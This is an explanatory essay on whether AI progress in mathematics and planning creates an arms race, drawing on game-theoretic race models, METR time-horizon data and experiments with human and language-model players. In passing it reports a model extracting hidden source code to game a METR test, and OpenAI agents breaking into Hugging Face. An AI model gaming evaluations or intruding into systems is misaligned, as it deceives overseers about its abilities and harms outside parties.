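# AI progress in mathematics and planning: does it create an arms race, and how could the competition be governed?

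## What an arms race in AI means, and who disputes the term

An arms race is a competition in which each rival builds up a capability because the others do, so each one's effort raises the others'. The textbook cases are Britain and Germany's competition to build battleships before 1914 and the United States and the Soviet Union's later competition to build nuclear weapons. Since the mid-2010s, politicians, executives and journalists have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence. They usually mean competition between the United States and China, or between developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

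Under this definition, two companies are in an arms race when one spends more than it had planned because of the other. If both expand because customers want more of their product, they are competing but not in an arms race. Racing is slightly different and means developing as fast as possible for fear that a rival might get there first. The usual worry is that racing reduces safety effort, which is the time, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to making a model safe and testing it, and the delay it accepts to do so. Testing takes time and chips that could otherwise be used to develop the model faster.

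States can enter an arms race without wanting one. Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe how this happens in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. One state takes defensive steps, another sees a threat in them and responds in kind, and both end up less secure. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. AI is prone to it because the same data centre can be used for drug research or cyberattacks, and a rival can't easily tell which.

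### Two games, two remedies

Whether rivals can stop racing depends on what each of them stands to gain by racing alone. Two standard games from game theory make the difference plain. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between holding back for the sake of safety and racing. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
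|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. So A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each gets 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Trust doesn't help, since A would race even if it were certain that B would not. In a single round, the players will both hold back only if the payoffs change, for instance through a penalty large enough to make racing alone worth less than 3. When the players meet repeatedly, the threat of later retaliation can partly substitute for such a penalty.

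In the stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, the top two payoffs trade places:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best to hold back if B holds back, and still does best to race if B races, so either mutual restraint or mutual racing can last. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A holds back whenever *p* is above one half. The remedy in this case is to assure A that B will hold back. Inspections, published test results or a visible pause by B could each be enough, without any penalty for racing.

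The payoff table that fits AI depends on how much the first developer gains and how likely a rushed model is to harm its own maker. People who expect the first superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) to give its maker lasting dominance will see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who expect an unsafe one to ruin the winner along with everyone else will see something closer to a stag hunt. The researcher Katja Grace has argued the latter point, and researchers have tried to quantify it with formal race models.

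### Three contests under one name

States compete for military power, and AI can add to it by finding targets, flying drones, attacking computer networks and speeding up command. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. This contest differs from earlier arms races because most breakthroughs in AI come from industry, as Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* points out. Governments are therefore competing with a technology whose pace they don't fully control.

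AI developers also compete for customers. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge, treats this as an ordinary fight for market share among a few large firms, close to a zero-sum game, and warns against assuming that nations compete in the same way. Companies that lose this contest lose revenue, but their country may still do very well out of AI, just as countries that made no early computers did well out of computing.

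Another contest is to be first to build a system that can improve AI itself. In what researchers call recursive self-improvement, a model speeds up work on its successor, which speeds up the work further, so a small lead might become a large one. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported that development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company investigating this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and one of its founders explained that the data could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

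Outsiders therefore can't check the number, and the stated reason is rivalry. The number is also imprecise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

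OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) succeed at research tasks. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says humans are still central there, but a rival reading these figures would be unlikely to feel free to slow down.

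The three contests overlap because the same few companies supply all of them, but they need to be considered separately because an argument that works for one often fails for another. For example, a US law that bound every American developer equally would reduce much of the pressure in the domestic market but do nothing about the Chinese military.

### Mathematics and planning as capabilities

Mathematics, as an AI capability, ranges from school arithmetic to proving new theorems. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions towards a goal by predicting their consequences. Examples include deciding which part of a program to rewrite first, which experiment to run next, or where to send a convoy. Writing a long proof takes both, because it involves choosing intermediate steps based on where they lead.

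AI has improved so fast at mathematics largely because a program can check the answers. In training, roughly, the model attempts a problem many times. A checker marks each attempt by comparing the final number with the correct one, running a test, or going through a formal proof, which is written so that software such as the Lean proof assistant can verify every step. Training then makes the reasoning behind the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this kind of signal a verifiable reward. It is cheap, and no human has to mark each attempt.

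It also makes progress easy for outsiders to see. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a set of grade-school problems on which, about five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% and a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. The researchers were elated by the model's result, but by 2023 the company's best model could solve such problems easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test.

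FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research institute Epoch AI, measures the most recent progress. At its launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, as the outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the later Tier 4 set had 43 problems instead of the original 50. Wrong answer keys may have lowered scores on the old version, but they can't account for a jump of that size. Epoch has since turned to problems with no known answer. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Each is written in Lean, and a system must prove or disprove it within a fixed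 budget.

Lean can certify the statement in a piece of code, but someone still has to confirm that it matches the statement in the paper. OpenAI released Lean code with its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of several famous problems it says its models have solved. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* adds that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one.

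Planning is harder to score, because most plans have no answer key. The best-known attempt is METR's time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed human experts on a range of tasks and then gave AI models the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's summary of the study (2025), task length is a useful measure because agents often have the skill for each step but fail to string many steps together. A longer horizon is therefore, in part, evidence of better planning.

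METR's older estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets METR's early 2026 update as showing closer to tenfold annual growth, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Naam's version of the chart, which uses the stricter standard of 80% success, shows horizons rising from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

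It is unclear how far these numbers can be trusted. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, about the level the best models had reached on the 50% measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, which shows how a capable model can game a test scored by a program.

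METR responded with new tasks, many of them longer or more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential growth on some capabilities and weaker results on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

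The gap is wider still in ordinary work. Naam calculates from figures OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On the benchmark trend, those tasks would be 33 and 41 times as long. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests.

Even on a single test, a model's score can vary widely with the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, which is about as direct a test of planning as exists, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle environments that it must work out by acting in them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a proprietary layer of software around it and 62.7% with the neutral standard layer.

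AI progress in mathematics and planning matters to rival governments because the skills may carry over to programming, codebreaking, research and military operations. Program code passes or fails its tests much as a proof passes or fails a check. Modern encryption rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so an AI that is better at mathematics might be able to break it. *AI #197*, by thezvi, notes that by early December 2026 three US agencies had issued a joint statement on recent cryptographic advances. Research and military operations both need long plans. The November results make it doubtful that the skills transfer as well to work without an answer key, but a rival may act before finding out. People can respond to a measure well before anyone has established what it measures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and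 businesspeople endlessly repost METR's chart, often to suggest that models will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### The case for calling it a race

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made the official case in 2021. In its final report, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, the commission said the United States would likely lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted, and that delay would leave a later generation with outdated tools against a modern adversary.

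Officials have since gone further. The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared the contest with the race to the Moon. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans enslaved to AI under Chinese control. The view crosses party lines. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, has said that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Arbel and Tokson collect these statements. The bluntest comes from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who wants the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

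The argument for haste has force only if falling behind would cause a loss that is both huge and lasting. Permanent subordination, for example, would outweigh almost any risk of haste. The statements mostly assume such a loss without arguing for it.

### The case against

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, deny that a lead in AI would last. They argue that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which ended the race to the Moon. In their view, a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable the other, and nobody in Washington has acknowledged planning to do that.

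Developers can also lose a lead when rivals learn their methods. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed that a model does better if it reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on the output. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge, however, that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on know-how that nobody can download.

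This argument is persuasive against a race with a prize at the end. It is much weaker against an arms race as defined above, which needs no finish line, just as the nuclear arms race had none. By Arbel and Tokson's own account, competitors saw that o1's method worked and redirected their efforts towards it. That is the reaction that makes an arms race, so the o1 example even counts against their argument.

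They also name the most likely exception to their argument, recursive self-improvement. They doubt that its returns would be exponential, given the limits of hardware and electricity, and they expect competitors to catch up once their own systems begin improving themselves too. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every twelve months, a follower six months behind has models that manage about 71% of the leader's length. If it doubles every two months, they manage one eighth. A six-month lead therefore matters far more when progress is faster, even if knowledge leaks just as quickly. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, there has been some movement toward the faster case, but Naam's figures for everyday work give reason to think the movement is small.

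Another objection is that the term benefits the companies that use it. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the industry had invoked the threat from China to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. It says the same argument has more recently helped the industry win subsidies and investment. Responsible Statecraft reports that Meta spent over $85 million on an influence campaign whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". AI Now concedes that the argument can also hurt companies, since the same rivalry was used to justify limits on chip exports, which closed off a large market for Nvidia and Oracle. A claim that is convenient for a company can still be true, but this evidence justifies asking for better proof when the person describing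 the race is also asking for money or an exemption.

The Bennett School essay calls the metaphor actively harmful for countries other than the United States and China. The metaphor makes AI policy look like a choice of sides, when these countries mostly need to find out which chips, data and models they depend on and where they could find alternatives.

Some commentary in Chinese media also rejects the term "race". *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), by the contributor Edemilson Paraná, is an opinion piece in the state-run weekly Beijing Review, not an official statement. Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real but argues that race talk is "performative", because acceleration looks rational to both sides if each assumes that restraint will let the other move ahead. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs more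 restrictions.

American critics had made the same point before him. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing in Britain, made an early version of it in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that the rhetoric of a race carries its own risks. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, traces the loop through the chip industry. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own semiconductor industry. This was China's third such round of investment in a decade, so it would probably have invested some of that money even without the American restrictions.

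If belief can create a race, showing that the belief began as a mistake does not end the race. In the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to race does best to race too, however that expectation arose. So even an American official who fully agrees with Arbel and Tokson still has to guess what Beijing believes.

### Three questions to ask of each case

To judge whether a particular AI result set off an arms race, one has to look at what rivals did afterwards and why, rather than argue about the term.

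If rivals spend more after a famous result but had fixed their budgets beforehand, the increase is little evidence that the result made them do more than they had already planned. Useful evidence would be a changed plan, a date brought forward, or a decision-maker who gave the rival's result as the reason.

Evidence that competition reduced safety effort would include shorter testing, postponed safeguards and staff moved to product work. Changes in total effort can mislead in either direction. OpenAI reports that its documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, with much of the growth after July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That increase may still be too little if the danger from the models grew faster than the safety teams did.

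Which rule or agreement would have changed the outcome depends partly on where the pressure came from. A company's pledge binds only that company, and a national law also binds its domestic competitors, but neither binds a foreign state. It also depends on whether the players needed a penalty or only assurance that the others would hold back too.

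## Models and experiments on racing and safety

Whether rivals need a penalty or only assurance depends on how much each gains and risks by racing, and nobody can look those amounts up. Researchers have modeled simplified races and worked out what a self-interested player would do. Some have also put people, and lately language models, in such races to test whether they behave as predicted.

### Winning by being less careful

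Most later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

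A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Vice President Vance's warning about Americans enslaved to AI under Chinese control implies an *e* close to 1.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of nearly *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So it stays out as long as

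*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap Δ is at least *e*.

If the gap is 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. The second team could overtake only by dropping all its precautions, which would gain it nothing. With *e* = 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. The second team could still win with safety just under 0.3, but letting the leader win is worth the same to it (0.6 × 0.5). Neither team wants a disaster or underestimates the chance of one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach such risks in small steps, each cutting its precautions in response to the other's last cut.

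The full model sets each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ, so the gap is random too. A higher µ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners, which always lowers the danger. The table shows the probability of disaster for µ = 0.9, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
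|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 55% | 10% | 82% | 64% |
| Only its own | 70% | 60% | 85% | 75% |
| Everybody's | 70% | 45% | 85% | 70% |

Adding teams raises the risk because it narrows the gap between the best two. With *n* teams, the average gap is µ/(*n* + 1), so when µ is 0.9 it falls from 0.3 with two teams to 0.15 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. More teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats a large field.

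In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses precautions for an average race, while one that knows it is barely ahead has to give up nearly all of them. Teams that know they have comfortable leads are more cautious, but not by enough to make up for this. Learning their own capability therefore makes the race more dangerous, but learning the other teams' capabilities as well doesn't always add to the danger. With *e* = 0.5, teams are safer knowing everybody's capability than only their own, so the conclusion in the paper's abstract that more knowledge means more danger doesn't always hold.

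In 2013 it was reasonable to assume that AI researchers didn't know where they stood, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That assumption is much less reasonable now that anyone can look up scores on FrontierMath or METR's chart. Armstrong and colleagues' more usable advice is to reduce enmity between groups by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams.

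### When firms can see and answer each other

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper in September 2026, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, or deliberately holding the growth of capability to the speed at which safety work advances. They ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them to.

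Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. The hazard can grow with the leader's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β.

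Start with two firms level with each other on the threshold, and let the hazard be a constant λ anywhere above it. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they may lose everything at the rate λ. A firm that earns 1 now and discounts future profits at a rate *r* values this at

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

If both keep to the threshold, capability grows at *g*, profits grow at *g*(α − β), and there is no hazard. That is worth

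1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Pacing is worth more than racing when its denominator is smaller, that is, when λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, profits grow by 4% a year in a race and by 2% a year under pacing. Both firms therefore prefer pacing once the hazard λ is above 0.02, or roughly a 2% chance of disaster each year.

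Below 2%, two such firms would keep racing even if they could sign a binding contract with each other, because neither wants to slow down when a disaster would cost them only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took account of what everyone else would lose. An agreement among developers can solve the problem of each fearing the others, but an outside rule or liability would be needed if all of them are content with a risk that falls mostly on other people.

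Preferring joint pacing is also not enough to achieve it, because each firm controls only its own speed. Suppose a leading firm on the threshold expects its rival to race regardless. If the leader slows from 1 to *g*, it gives up 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time, each worth α. It avoids the hazard for a while but doesn't get the benefit β of its rival slowing too. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ > (1 − *g*)α, which is a stricter condition than the one for joint pacing. The two conditions divide the possibilities into three regions. The example assumes α = 0.10 and β = 0.06.

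| Hazard | In the example, per year | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 2% | Only racing |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 5% | Only pacing |

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

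In the middle region, the firms are in the stag hunt described earlier. The temptation to race need not be large. In one of the paper's worked examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows gets 0.3448 from racing on and 0.3396 from waiting for the rival to catch up, a difference of 1.5%. The region is (1 − *g*)β wide, so the more a rival's progress hurts, the wider the range of hazards at which firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants. Firms that remember past behaviour can hold each other to pacing here by threatening to race forever after any breach. (Other proposals use sabotage as the threat.)

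Faster safety research helps even without an agreement. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 2% to 1% and from 5% to 2.5%. But if the hazard starts from zero and rises steadily with distance, even very fast safety research doesn't always rule out a race.

The starting point matters too. An AI model already above the threshold keeps creating risk during a pause until safety work catches up. If the leader is too far above the threshold, it prefers to keep racing and preserve its lead, even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. How these results apply to Anthropic or OpenAI depends on whether their AI models are above the threshold and how high the hazard is, and nobody has measured either. The theoretical model is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. Someone who puts the hazard at 1% a year and someone who puts it at 10% should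 expect different results from a voluntary pause, even if they agree about everything else.

### Two results about transparency

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know least, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Both findings can be right because information plays a different role in each model.

Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy by supposing that a firm's new models become visible, earn money and create risk only after a lag *L*. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unseen during the lag and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. In between, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough, and the longest permitted lag shrinks quickly as the hazard falls towards the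 lower cutoff. With the example values above and a discount rate of 8%, that limit is about six years at a hazard of 3%, just under three years at 2.5% and less than seven months at 2.1%. The inputs are invented, so the exact lags mean little, but the pattern shows how much more openness an agreement needs when the firms are only slightly better off keeping it.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams have no agreement with each other. They learn where they rank, and a team that finds its lead is small has a reason to cut its precautions at once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn whether their rivals are cheating on an agreement, and a firm has a reason not to cheat if it knows its rival will soon find out. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to *Racing to the Precipice* that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements.

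It would therefore make sense to reveal whether a developer is keeping to an agreed limit, but as little as possible about how close its rivals are to overtaking it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-level access who check a developer's safety practice, and give METR as an example. Such an evaluator could confirm that a limit was holding without publishing a score. METR's partly redacted November report on Anthropic came closer to doing the opposite, because rivals learned that the company was speeding up but couldn't check by how much.

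But openness doesn't guarantee restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with a lag, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race no matter how short the lag is, so a firm that sees everything its rival does may still see it racing.

### When a pause serves the state that pauses

Governments have more at stake than profit, and the usual objection to a moratorium on superintelligence is that any state would gain by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a state would gain depends on how bad a disaster would be. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and both get −*C* in a catastrophe. *C* can be larger than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice*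 it is never worse than losing to a hated rival. If a state that races wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe (safety *s* = 0.85), a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

Racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses. The size of the improvement depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about who will win, or whether anyone can. Let *q* be the probability that a state would lose if both made the same choice. It should then answer a pause with a pause when

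*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1,

and it should pause even against a rival that races when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states (*q* = 0.5, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1), both race if each thinks a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If each thinks it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, the states are in another stag hunt. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a credible promise to share the benefits would make a pause easier to reach.

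Suppose instead that the states are unequal, and the stronger one would win 95% of the time if both raced or both paused. The stronger state then does best to pause whenever the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is above zero, because it expects to win anyway. The weaker state can raise its chance of winning from about 5% to 19% by racing while the leader pauses, and it does so unless *C* is above 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion. It suggests that a government asking the leader to slow down should give at least as much attention to the state in second place.

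When both states pause in this model, they still compete, and one of them still wins superintelligence and everything that goes with it, but without the risk. A moratorium would deny that prize to both. The model therefore describes an agreement to build very carefully, and it supports a ban less than the paper's argument implies. It also leaves out how either state would check that the other had paused, which the paper acknowledges as a separate obstacle.

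The paper cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of national safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly see the cost as high. Pete Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment is evidence against this. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a prohibition that the paper discusses.

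In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) makes a related argument without equations. She distinguishes what people are doing from what would be in their interest. Chess champions may be playing fiercely, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament in the sense that matters. Likewise, developers can be going as fast as possible even if their situation doesn't reward speed. She compares them to cities hauling large wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that another city will get its horse inside first, even though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

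Grace's distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications hold only if the rewards favour speed, and everyone hurrying doesn't establish that they do. Grace doesn't show that the rewards favour restraint either. Whether they do depends on the same unknown risk as in the formal models.

A city that refuses a Trojan horse is safe from the soldiers inside it, but a developer that holds back is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes if one developer's disaster would harm everyone. Restraint alone therefore provides less safety than Grace's image suggests. Her argument is strongest against a government or company that treats its rivals' commitment to racing as fixed, because those rivals may be rushing out of a mistake about their own interests that could be corrected.

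### A laboratory race with human players

All these models assume players who calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do in a race with fixed rewards. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved them forward by 1.0, and an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. An unsafe step also earned a higher immediate payoff. Against a safe rival it earned 2.4, compared with 1 for a safe step, and against an unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6.

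The game lasted at least five rounds. Each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players never knew when the game would end. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Winners, including tied ones, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

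The prize gives players a strong incentive to take unsafe steps, even at 90%. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always take the safe step expect 59 points each. If one of them takes a single unsafe step, that player wins the whole prize, runs only a 10% risk of a setback, and expects about 99 points. Two players who take only unsafe steps expect about 7. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a player needs to be only slightly less careful than the rival to win.

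The researchers registered two predictions before running the study, and the data supported neither. Players took unsafe steps about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% (the researchers added the 10% group later). Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task also didn't predict their choices in the race. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

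The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just taken a safe step, the odds that the player's next step would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just taken an unsafe step. Players whose first step was unsafe were also more likely to take unsafe steps later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were further behind took more unsafe steps, but the result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and missed it in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just taken an unsafe step against a safe rival, the estimated effect was the opposite, with players who were further behind taking fewer unsafe steps. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed,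 so the study needs to be repeated before anyone relies on them. Each choice also depends on everything earlier in the game, so even the imitation effect is only an association.

A game like this can show how people respond to rewards set by a researcher, but not that developers face the same rewards. Every pair in this one had a rival, so without a comparison group that faced no competition, the experiment can't establish that competition itself made people less careful. A setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model hits both firms. The game also leaves out that real developers talk to each other, answer to regulators and have a reputation to lose. It does give researchers a reason to check whether real developers cut their testing soon after seeing a rival do so.

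### The same race with language models

Both researchers then joined a team based in Ho Chi Minh City that gave the game to AI models, with the same step lengths and the same minimum of five rounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players. Over the first five rounds, humans took the unsafe step 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

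GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, but it predicted very little of GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 came closest to basing its choices on calculated risk, taking nearly every unsafe step when the maximum risk was low and almost none when it was high. Each model kept to a fairly narrow part of the range of behaviour, while the human players covered nearly all of it.

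The team also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe steps rose from 16% to 27% and then fell to 22%, which doesn't match the steady worsening that Armstrong and colleagues predict for most cases. The comparison isn't a fair test of their model, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. When the researchers asked one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about it, the model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the larger models. Telling a model that the company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised the rate of unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points.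 An AI agent's instructions may therefore affect its behavior in a race more than any disposition of its own. This matters if developers or governments use such agents for advice on a race, but it is weak evidence of how the people in charge would decide.

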